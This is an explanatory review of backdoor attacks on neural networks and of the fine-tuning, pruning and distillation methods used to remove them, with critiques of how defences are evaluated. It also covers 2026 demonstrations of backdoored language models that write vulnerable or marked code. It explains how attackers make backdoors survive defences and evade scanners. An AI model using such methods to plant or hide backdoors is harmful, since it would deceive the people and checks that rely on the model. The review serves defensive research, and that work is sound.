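# Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

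## What a backdoor is and what it means to reconstruct a model

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network that makes it give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a text, or a property of the input such as its length. Attackers usually insert the backdoor during training, which uses examples to set the network's numerical weights.

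The problem exists because few people train their own networks from scratch. Most download finished models from public repositories, rent a cloud service to do the training, or collect training data from the internet, and a stranger can interfere at each of those points. Someone who suspects interference can discard the model, but often they would rather keep it and try to remove the backdoor by changing or replacing the weights. This is called model reconstruction, and its main procedures are fine-tuning, pruning and distillation. Researchers studying attacks have trained backdoors to survive all three, so a defender who has run one of these procedures still has to check whether it worked.

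### How poisoned training images make a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of U.S. traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each copy, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs and put them into the training set. Adding such examples is called poisoning, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. The target label is the class that the attacker wants triggered images to receive, in this case "speed limit".

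Training then runs as usual. It adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and nothing in the procedure separates a false label from a true one. A yellow square that always comes with the same label is also an easy pattern to learn, so networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, describes a defence that relies on this difference in speed.

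The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An ordinary test would not have caught this, since it would include no stop signs with yellow squares. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the backdoored network had an error rate of 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer choosing by test score would have picked the backdoored one. That network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the digits carrying the trigger. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone cannot detect the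 attack. In the road-sign experiment, however, when the trigger was a sticker of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the average over all classes fell by only about three points. A class-by-class comparison might have raised suspicion, but it would have required a version of the model without the backdoor, which a buyer rarely has.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, write the attacker's problem as one quantity to minimise:

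standard risk + λ₁ × backdoor risk + λ₂ × perceivable risk

The standard risk is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. The backdoor risk is the share of triggered images that fail to get the attacker's label, or one minus the attack success rate (ASR). The perceivable risk is the share of poisoned images that a person or a program would spot as tampered with. The two λ's are the weights the attacker gives to the backdoor and perceivable risks. In the road-sign attack, λ₂ is zero because the sticker is in plain view and the attacker relies on nobody looking through the training images.

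### The attacks that recur in the experiments

Papers on defences tend to test against the same few attacks. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used every attack in the table below except SIG. The last column mostly follows the classification by Wu and colleagues.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
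| BadNets | The same visible patch on every poisoned image | Training data |
| Blended | One fixed pattern, mixed faintly into the whole image | Training data |
| Label-consistent (LC) | A visible local pattern, on images that already belong to the target class and that the attacker has made hard to classify | Training data |
| SIG | A faint fixed pattern across the whole image, again with correct labels | Training data |
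| SSBA | An invisible pattern, different for each image, which a second neural network hides in the pixels | Training data |
| Adap-Blend | A blended pattern, with the poison arranged so that poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network | Training data |
| TrojanNN | A visible patch computed from the network itself, so as to excite chosen neurons strongly | Training process |
| Input-aware | A visible pattern that a trained generator makes afresh for each image | Training process |
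| WaNet | A slight geometric warp of the whole image | Training process |

In LC and SIG, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person who checks labels against pictures finds nothing wrong. In LC, the attacker first spoils the features by which the network would normally recognise the class, so the network comes to depend on the trigger. Li and colleagues note that attacks of this kind are stealthier but usually less effective. SSBA, Input-aware and WaNet give each image its own trigger. This matters because many defences search for a single repeated pattern, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists input-specific triggers among those that such defences still struggle with.

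### Two kinds of attacker

A data-only attacker can only add examples to the training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied the weakest form of this attacker, who knew neither the design of the network nor the rest of its training data. The victim was a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images. Five poisoned images were enough to make it misidentify inputs resembling one chosen picture. Around 50 were enough to make a reusable pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses, work as a trigger with an ASR above 90%. Fifty images are less than 0.01% of that training set, and a single dishonest member of a data-collection team could add them.

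The data-only attacker has a real handicap, though. The victim still chooses the training settings, runs the training and can inspect every example.

A training-control attacker trains or edits the model and hands over the result. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, this attacker may poison the data, alter settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand, as long as the model has the architecture the customer ordered and passes the customer's accuracy check. When the victim downloads a published model, the attacker also chooses the architecture. Li and colleagues compare victims who use someone else's data, training platform, or model, and observe that the attacker's powers grow and the defender's shrink with each case in that order. An attacker who controls the training can therefore also use any attack that works through data alone.

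Most methods for making a backdoor survive reconstruction assume an attacker who controls training, because they work by changing what the training optimises. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, assume either a hostile cloud platform or a malicious upload to a model repository. This assumption is stronger than the one Chen and colleagues needed, but it is plausible because anyone who publishes a model meets it. The assumption also fits the typical user of reconstruction, who has someone else's weights and cannot see how they were produced.

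### What a backdoor costs in 2026

Digital Trends reported on 19 July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had backdoored an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download and alter. Ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. The work took roughly an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

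A demonstration by the security company AISLE gives firmer numbers on how selective such a backdoor can be. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada modified five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM by training a small add-on set of weights for each. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30 in computing. Each model then added one harmless marker line whenever it repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Across 941 test prompts, the marker appeared in all 613 kernel tasks, most of them on files absent from the training data, and in none of the other 328. The models also fixed the bug correctly every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the patch worked would have approved it. The trigger is the kind of code the model is working on, so there is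 no secret word to search for.

In both demonstrations, someone modifies a finished model. Attacking a language model through its training data alone also takes little effort. Mada cites joint work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, roughly regardless of model size. The backdoor in those experiments made the model output gibberish, which is easy to measure during training. Anthropic points out that many backdoors with more harmful effects, such as writing vulnerable code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning for the task, so the figure of 250 may not apply to them.

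### Where reconstruction fits among the defences

A defender who has the training data can find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain, because these examples often form their own cluster in the network's internal representation of a class. Adap-Blend is designed to defeat this method. Someone who has only downloaded the model can't filter the training data because they don't have it.

Such a person can try to detect a bad model and refuse to use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) provides the basis for a scanner of open-weight language models. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoning data. It extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and scores each by its effect on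 the model. A trigger produces a distinctive pattern of attention and makes the output much less random, and approximate versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. The scanner then returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. It needs the model files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and does not cover every kind of backdoor. One like Mada's, where the trigger is a topic, seems hard to find with a search that begins with fragments of text. A defender who correctly detects a backdoor still has a model they cannot use.

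A defender can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs. Li and colleagues describe a technique that overlays other images on a suspicious input. The model then gives a clean image many different labels, but keeps giving the same label to an image with a strong fixed trigger. The backdoor stays in the model, so the filter has to run for as long as the model is in use. Abbasi and colleagues report that Input-aware triggers evade this filter.

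Reconstruction changes the model itself. The defender needs access to the weights and, for most methods, a small set of trusted examples called the clean set, but does not need the original training data or any knowledge of the trigger. If reconstruction succeeds, the defender has a working model that classifies even triggered inputs correctly. Some defences first estimate what the trigger looks like and use that estimate to guide the repair, which makes the repair more effective when the estimate is good.

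Fine-tuning means training the suspect model further on the clean set. No example in that set pairs the trigger with the target label, so the defender relies on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on other data.

Pruning means deleting neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. In the simplest version, the defender runs the clean set through the network and removes the neurons that barely activate, assuming that ordinary classification does not need them.

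Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, on clean inputs. The student can be a new network or the suspect model itself. The defender hopes the imitation will pass on the teacher's ordinary skill without the backdoor.

### The two assumptions underneath

Zhao and colleagues trace these defences to two assumptions. The first is that triggered inputs make the same neurons output different values than clean inputs do. If so, further training on clean data can return those activations to normal. The second is that triggered inputs use extra decision paths, where a decision path is the set of neurons that carries an input to its label. If so, the defender can remove the extra path with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

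There was early evidence for both. In the last convolutional layer of their road-sign network (the last of the layers that pick out visual features), Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired if and only if the sticker was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. The digit network had filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger. They could see no such early filters in the road-sign network, and suspected that it built up its trigger detector gradually over many layers because signs appear at many sizes and angles. The backdoor's location therefore differed between the two networks, even though their makers had not tried to hide it.

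Neither assumption has to hold. The attacker's objective, as Li and colleagues write it, covers accuracy, the success of the attack and the visibility of the poison, but not which neurons produce the backdoor behaviour. Separate backdoor neurons are therefore an unplanned by-product of training. An attacker who controls training can influence which neurons are used by adding a term that penalises any difference between the way triggered and clean inputs pass through the network. Venom, the method of Zhao and colleagues, works this way.

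## How to measure what a reconstruction removed

Measuring attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger, which someone who suspects a downloaded model usually doesn't have. The evidence about a reconstruction method therefore comes from researchers who plant a backdoor themselves, run the method and measure the ASR that remains. Defenders then have to judge how far those results apply to their own model. To help them do so, researchers should report ASR and clean accuracy before and after the defence, the same figures for an unpoisoned model, the size and source of the clean set, the defence's settings, and the variation between repeated runs.

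### Before and after

Zhao and colleagues measured the BadNets attack on an image network called VGG19-BN, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Before any defence, the ASR was 95.06% and clean accuracy was 90.78%. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR by 89 points, to 5.93%, and clean accuracy by two points, to 88.80%. A network trained without the backdoor reached 92.23% clean accuracy, so the attack had already lowered accuracy by about a point and a half.

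The "before" figures matter because some backdoors never take hold. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the label-consistent attack had an ASR of only 17.15% with no defence, so a low figure afterwards would prove little. Results can also vary between runs of the same attack. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, trained a WaNet backdoor eleven times with BackdoorBench's standard settings. Eight runs gave an ASR between 94% and 99%, but the other three gave 37%, 64% and 75%. Clean accuracy was normal in all eleven, so only a test with the trigger could tell them apart. At that rate, a study that reports a single run of this attack has a more than one in four chance of starting with a weak backdoor, and may give the defence too much credit for removing it.

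ASR also doesn't show what the model does with a triggered image when the attack fails. If a stop sign with a sticker used to be classified as "speed limit" and is now classified as "warning", ASR has fallen but the car still doesn't stop. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. The two add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered images that the attacker no longer controls but the model still gets wrong. In BackdoorBench, this remainder was larger on datasets with more classes.

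### When a low ASR means a broken model

A network that can no longer classify anything can't reliably give the attacker's label either, so it can pass a test that only measures attack success rate. This happened with an early version of Xu and colleagues' code for ANP, a method that prunes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. A backdoor counted as removed if the attack success rate was 5% or less, and some of the pruned networks that passed had a clean accuracy of 10%, which is what guessing achieves on ten classes. Xu and colleagues now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 percentage points of its original value.

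Severely damaging a model can also raise its ASR. The damaged network may give every image the same label, in which case its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise. This probably explains some results in *SoK*, a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025). *SoK* applied NAD, which distils a fine-tuned copy of the model back into the original, to networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing, while the average ASR was 50%. The average was also 50% for networks whose training data had not been poisoned.

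Overall accuracy can also hide damage. If one of C equally large classes loses δ points, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C, and gains in other classes can cancel that drop. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) found such a case with D3, a method that pushes a model's weights away from their backdoored values. On CIFAR-100 with the Input-aware attack, D3 cut ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. ANP, used against BadNets, lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy in one class by 52 points.

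That class was the attacker's target. However, in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target was not the worst-hit class in any run. An evaluator therefore has to check every class, not just the target. This takes no extra testing, because the results already collected can be broken down by class.

### What a never-poisoned model adds

A model with no backdoor still misclassifies some triggered images as the target class. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes the attack success rate (ASR) of the backdoored model and a matching clean one on the same triggered images, so the difference isolates the backdoor's effect.

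Running a defence on a clean model also shows what it does to any network, poisoned or not. Xu and colleagues trained a twin for each backdoored network, with the same recipe and random seed, and ran the same defence on both. (BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000, too few to install the backdoor.) With BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 1.01 points and the twin's by 0.13. SAU, a method that fine-tunes the model against artificial trigger-like disturbances, lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70. Because SAU did more harm to the network without a backdoor, the 1.39-point loss can't be attributed to the backdoor's removal.

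Comparison with the twins also explained why fine-tuning a WaNet model in BackdoorBench raises its clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced the gain to a line in the configuration file that made the benchmark train its WaNet models without ever lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. The models were under-trained, so almost any further training improved them, and fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by 1.99 points too. With that line corrected, the average effect of fine-tuning, fine-pruning (pruning followed by fine-tuning) and NAD on the twins changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two had based a claim of no loss of accuracy on such under-trained models. The error distorts comparisons between attacks and any claim that a defence improves the model, but it doesn't change how defences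 rank on a single attack, because they all start from the same model.

### The clean set, the settings and the luck of the run

How much accuracy a network loses to a defence depends heavily on how much clean data the defence gets. When Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning on never-poisoned networks, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. They also found that the main experiments for several well-known defences used clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, and that one paper gave no size. The accuracy losses reported in those papers therefore can't be compared directly.

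The source of the clean set matters as well. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the clean set at 5% of the training set's size and varied where the images came from. Clean images from the model's own training data preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place. Unseen images could remove more of it, for instance when plain fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. Synthetic images, images with altered brightness and images from another dataset all reduced accuracy considerably. The results for unseen and outside images are the most relevant to someone who downloaded the model.

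A small change in settings can determine whether a defense works. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned fourteen separately trained BadNets models. ASR fell to 5% or less in all fourteen at a learning rate of 0.05, in one at 0.02 and in none at 0.01. Whether fine-tuning removes BadNets therefore depends on the learning rate, which a summary table may leave out.

The results also depend on how the researchers chose the settings. BackdoorBench picks ANP's pruning threshold using ASR on the test set, which requires the trigger. Under a rule that a real defender could follow, ANP's accuracy loss on the BadNets twins rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Song and colleagues likewise used ASR to choose which repaired version of each model to report. That suits their purpose of showing hidden damage in repairs that look successful, but a defender without the trigger couldn't make the same choice.

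Results vary even when everything is fixed. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half. Repeating only the repair on one backdoored model, as Song and colleagues did, captures part of this variation. An evaluator has to plant the backdoor again each time to capture the rest, as the failed WaNet runs show.

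### BackdoorBench and its single score

Shared benchmarks fix many of these choices in advance. Wu and colleagues put 20 attacks and 32 defences into one codebase and tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences. They used four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. Defences based on fine-tuning get a clean set of 5% of the training data.

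Without a defense, a higher poisoning rate gives a stronger backdoor, but ASR after fine-tuning first rises with the rate and then drops sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits its clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. With the label-consistent attack, the model's accuracy on the fine-tuning images was 99% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 92% at 10%. Tests run only at 10%, the rate Zhao and colleagues used for seven of their eight attacks, may therefore overstate how well fine-tuning removes backdoors.

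To rank defences, the benchmark combines the two main measurements into a defence effectiveness rate:

(drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Both drops are fractions, and a negative drop counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1. The score has a weakness because it counts a point of ASR and a point of accuracy equally. A defence that cuts ASR from 95% to zero by lowering accuracy from 90% to 10% scores 0.575, which ranks it above doing nothing even though the resulting model is unusable.

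### The Attack Survivability Rate

Zhao and colleagues proposed the Attack Survivability Rate to measure, from the attacker's side, how much of an attack is left after a defence. It treats accuracy losses differently above and below 10 percentage points, which they take from earlier work as the most a defender would accept. Let A₀ and A₁ be clean accuracy before and after the defence, and S₁ the attack success rate (ASR) after it, all as fractions.

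If accuracy falls by 10 points or less:

score = 0.95 × S₁ + 0.05 × (A₁ − A₀ + 0.10) / (1.10 − A₀)

If accuracy falls by more than 10 points:

score = 0.50 × S₁ + 0.50 × (A₀ − A₁ − 0.10) / (A₀ − 0.10)

In the first branch, the defender accepts the repaired model, so the remaining ASR gets nearly all the weight. The small second term rises with accuracy, because the defender has no reason to doubt the repair if the model still performs well. In the second branch, half the score comes from the remaining ASR and half from how far accuracy has fallen past the limit.

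The three cases below use CIFAR-10 and VGG19-BN. In two of them, Zhao and colleagues strengthened the attack with Venom. BNP prunes neurons with unusual activation patterns. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fine-tuning | 90.78 → 88.80 | 5.93 | 0.95 × 5.93 + 0.05 × 41.73 | 7.72 |
| Venom-BadNets, fine-tuning | 90.12 → 90.30 | 71.77 | 0.95 × 71.77 + 0.05 × 51.21 | 70.74 |
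| Venom-WaNet, BNP | 85.45 → 25.94 | 93.92 | 0.50 × 93.92 + 0.50 × 65.62 | 79.77 |

In the BadNets case, accuracy fell by 1.98 points, which is 8.02 points short of the limit. Dividing 8.02 by the possible 19.22 gives the 41.73% in the calculation. The score of 7.72 is close to the plain ASR, as it is for the Venom version. In cases like these, the formula adds little to the two raw numbers.

In the Venom-WaNet case, by contrast, BNP left the backdoor almost untouched but cut the model's accuracy on clean images to about 25%. Accuracy fell 49.51 points past the limit, out of a possible 75.45, and this excess contributes nearly 33 of the score's 79.77 points. By the same formula, a model reduced to guessing, with an ASR of zero, would still score about 43, and it seems strange to say that 43% of an attack survived when the backdoor does nothing.

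Zhao and colleagues' reason is that a defender who sees a wrecked model will throw it away and go back to the undefended one, where the backdoor still works. This argument has some merit, since undefended Venom-WaNet had an ASR of 98.47%, and a defender who keeps using it gains nothing from BNP. But it holds only if the wrecked model and the original are the only choices. A defender could also discard both or try another method. Plain fine-tuning reduced the same Venom-WaNet model's ASR to 42.46%, with a clean accuracy of 91.27%.

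The formula is also only partly consistent with its rationale. If the defender returns to the undefended model, that model's ASR is the one that matters. CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, cut Venom-BadNets' accuracy from 90.12% to 73.11% and left an ASR of 3.02%, yet the score was only 5.88. A defender who accepts at most a 10-point accuracy loss would reject the pruned model and return to the original, which has an ASR of 96.03%.

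Very different outcomes can also get nearly the same score. After CLP, ordinary WaNet had an ASR of 81.43% and had lost 13.8 points of accuracy, and it scored 43.24. The Venom version had an ASR of 42.94% with its accuracy intact, and it scored 43.03. A reader who sees only the scores would conclude that Venom made no difference against CLP. The score is usable as a rough average over many attacks and defences, but a decision about one model also requires its accuracy and ASR. Even a low ASR on the original trigger doesn't rule out a dormant backdoor.

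### How far the rankings move

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences, to learn whether practitioners can use published evaluations to choose a defence. About 73% of the papers used the small datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. Roughly 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Those counts include papers on detecting backdoors, which have less reason to report accuracy, so the gap is probably smaller for papers on reconstruction. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

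They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. The 2,798 that succeeded took over 170 days of computing. The experiments covered 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers), five attacks, four network designs, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), and poisoning rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Every defence ran with the default settings from its published code.

The ranking of the defences changed completely between datasets. The table shows results for three of the defences at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and networks. Metasift picks out clean examples from poisoned data before training, so it is not a reconstruction method. I-BAU fine-tunes a model against simulated triggers.

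| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

NAD was the best all-round defence on CIFAR-100 but ineffective on ImageNet-1K, while Metasift showed the opposite pattern. PDB, which works during training, did well on both smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU would look excellent on ImageNet-1K if judged by ASR alone.

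These reversals reflect default settings more than the methods themselves. An engineer who saw accuracy fall to 0.1% would change the settings and try again, and Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences. Tuning might make some of them work, given how much the learning rate mattered for Xu and colleagues. But a defender who runs a method's published code unchanged on a new kind of model is doing what these experiments did, and has little reason to expect the published result.

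Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise variety over number when choosing datasets, networks and attacks, and put the same effort into tuning every defence in a comparison. They also ask researchers to repeat runs, publish their code, and report the spread of results, running times, and clean accuracy when the defence is applied to a model with no backdoor. Finally, they ask for a test against an attacker who knows the defence and trains the backdoor to withstand it, which only about 58% of the papers had included.

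## Fine-tuning on clean data, and backdoors trained to resist forgetting

Fine-tuning, the simplest form of reconstruction, carries on the suspect model's training with the clean set. At each step, the training program computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and then changes the weights by this rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the current batch of images. If the model already does well on those images, the gradient is usually small.

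No image in the clean set carries the trigger, so the loss is the same whether or not the backdoor works. Fine-tuning shifts the weights to fit the clean images, and if they shift far enough, the backdoor decays as a side effect. This is catastrophic forgetting, a problem for people who want one network to learn several tasks in turn, because the weights that hold the first task change to fit the second. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that a defender can exploit this forgetting.

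### Why a clean set may hardly move the weights

A backdoored model usually performs its main task well, so its loss on clean images is close to zero when fine-tuning starts. The gradient is therefore small, and further training changes the model little.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, checked this explanation on a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor. They fine-tuned it for 100 passes over a clean set of 5% of the training data, at the original learning rate. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, while clean accuracy went from 93.44% to 92.48%. In the last convolutional layer, the overall size of the weights barely changed for most of the 512 neurons. The team measured each neuron's part in the backdoor by how much the trigger alters its activation. Gradients were small for all the neurons and no larger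 for those most involved, so fine-tuning had no particular effect on the neurons behind the backdoor.

In the same set of experiments, plain fine-tuning cut the attack success rates of two other backdoors, BadNets and WaNet, to 1.70% and 1.26%, but left SSBA's at 90.04%. The average over ten attacks was 38.81%.

More clean data helps against some attacks. For Input-aware, ASR after fine-tuning was 69.51% with 1% of the training data, 65.85% with 5% and 10.44% with 10%. For TrojanNN, it was 99.70%, 35.50% and 99.61%, which looks more like random variation between runs than an effect of the amount of clean data.

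### Choosing a learning rate

The obvious remedy for small gradients is a higher learning rate. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ordinary BadNets models at two learning rates, as a baseline for a new attack. The clean set was 5% of the training data, and the network was ResNet-18, a common image classifier. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and ImageNet-10 has ten classes from ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

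| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Rate 0.005 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.54 / 99.64 | 90.17 / 14.08 | 88.68 / 1.79 |
| GTSRB | 96.62 / 99.99 | 97.30 / 93.31 | 97.21 / 3.09 |
| ImageNet-10 | 89.65 / 99.36 | 73.27 / 6.71 | 51.38 / 10.47 |

On CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate removed most of the backdoor that remained after fine-tuning at the lower rate, and accuracy fell by another 1.5 points. On ImageNet-10, accuracy fell by 38 points. The clean set there held only about 500 images, which may explain the larger drop. Large steps move the weights away from values that work across the full variety of the original training data, and a few hundred images provide too little information to bring them back.

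On GTSRB, the two learning rates gave almost the same accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 93% of the time after fine-tuning at one rate and 3% at the other. A defender can measure accuracy but not ASR. They can sometimes tell from a drop in accuracy that the learning rate is too high, but they can't tell from any measurement on clean images that it is too low.

Copying a learning rate from a paper doesn't solve the problem either, because the right value depends on the network, the batch size, the number of passes and how the attacker trained the model, which the defender doesn't know. Here 0.01 was enough for BadNets on CIFAR-10, whereas Xu and colleagues needed 0.05.

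### Forgetting on purpose

In SEAM, the method in *Selective Amnesia*, the defender gives every image in a small clean set a random incorrect label and trains the model on the result. The model's answers now count as wrong, so the loss jumps and the gradient is large. The layers near the output change a great deal, and the model loses its ability to do its intended task along with the backdoor. With ten classes, this stage ends once accuracy is below 20%.

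The defender then trains on correct labels. Performance on the intended task recovers quickly because the earlier layers, which extract visual features, have changed much less. Nothing in the clean images would retrain the backdoor, so it should not return.

On handwritten digits, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Zhu, Tang and colleagues used 0.1% of the training data for the first stage and 10% for the second. They scored each repair by the gap between clean accuracy and ASR. With only 0.1% of the training data available, SEAM reached a gap of around 90% in less than a minute. Fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, a trigger-reconstruction method, took about an hour to reach gaps between 50% and a little over 70%.

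The SEAM paper also includes a proof that random labelling causes the most forgetting possible with a fixed set of images. The proof approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, which is most accurate for small changes, but SEAM makes large ones. SEAM's speed and small data requirement are better reasons to try it. The clean images must resemble those the model will process in use, since the second stage uses them to restore the model's performance.

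### FT-SAM: disturbing the weights

Zhu, Wei and colleagues took a different route to a larger gradient. Their method, FT-SAM, asks for weights that classify clean images well even after someone nudges those weights in the worst possible direction. In symbols, with w for the weights, ε for the nudge and L for the loss on the clean set:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε), for all ε with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

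T is a diagonal matrix that holds the absolute value of each weight, and ρ sets the size of the nudge. Dividing by the weights lets a large weight move further than a small one within the same limit.

Each training step has two parts. The program first estimates the worst nudge from the gradient:

ε = ρ × T²∇L / ‖T∇L‖

It then computes the gradient again at the nudged weights w + ε and uses that gradient to update the original weights w. The model does worse on clean images at the nudged position, so there is an error to correct even if the original loss was close to zero. Because T appears squared, a weight three times as large as another with the same gradient gets nine times the nudge.

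The team chose this emphasis because, in the backdoored models they examined, the neurons most involved in the backdoor also tended to have the largest weights. Perhaps a trigger needs a strong signal to override the rest of the picture. FT-SAM shrank those neurons' weights the most. But this correlation was found in models whose makers weren't trying to avoid it, and an attacker who controls training could try to spread the backdoor over many small weights.

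Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared FT-SAM with earlier defences on PreAct-ResNet18, using a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The CIFAR-10 figures below are averages over ten attacks, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are averages over eight. Tiny ImageNet has larger images than CIFAR-10 and 200 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: ASR |
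|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.24% | 95.71% | 56.35% | 89.64% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.83% | 38.81% | 55.75% | 41.76% |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.89% | 63.38% | 54.73% | 49.01% |
| I-BAU | 88.19% | 5.73% | 52.42% | 60.54% |
| FT-SAM | 92.10% | 2.47% | 52.18% | 1.16% |

FT-SAM had the lowest ASR in both cases, but it lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by four points. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose because two of the poisoned models started at about 84.5% and had room to improve. FT-SAM also worked with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, reducing the Blended attack's ASR to 3.01%, compared with 87.98% after plain fine-tuning. FT-SAM's developers ran these tests themselves, with ρ set to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet. They found that smaller values may leave part of a complex backdoor in place.

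### Neural Cleanse and I-BAU: training against a trigger

Plain fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact because no clean image activates it. If a defender could add the trigger to clean images and keep the correct labels, the loss would be large, and training would reduce it by breaking the link between the trigger and the target label. The defender doesn't have the trigger, but can search for something that has the same effect.

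Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search one label at a time. A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × Δ

For each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest mask that makes the model assign that label to images of every other class. In a clean model, getting any picture classified as a "speed limit" should take a large mask. If the model has a backdoor for that label, the attacker's trigger already produces this result, so the smallest mask can't be larger than the trigger. The defender therefore looks for a label whose mask is abnormally small compared with the others. That label is the suspected target, and the defender uses the pattern found for it in place of the trigger during retraining.

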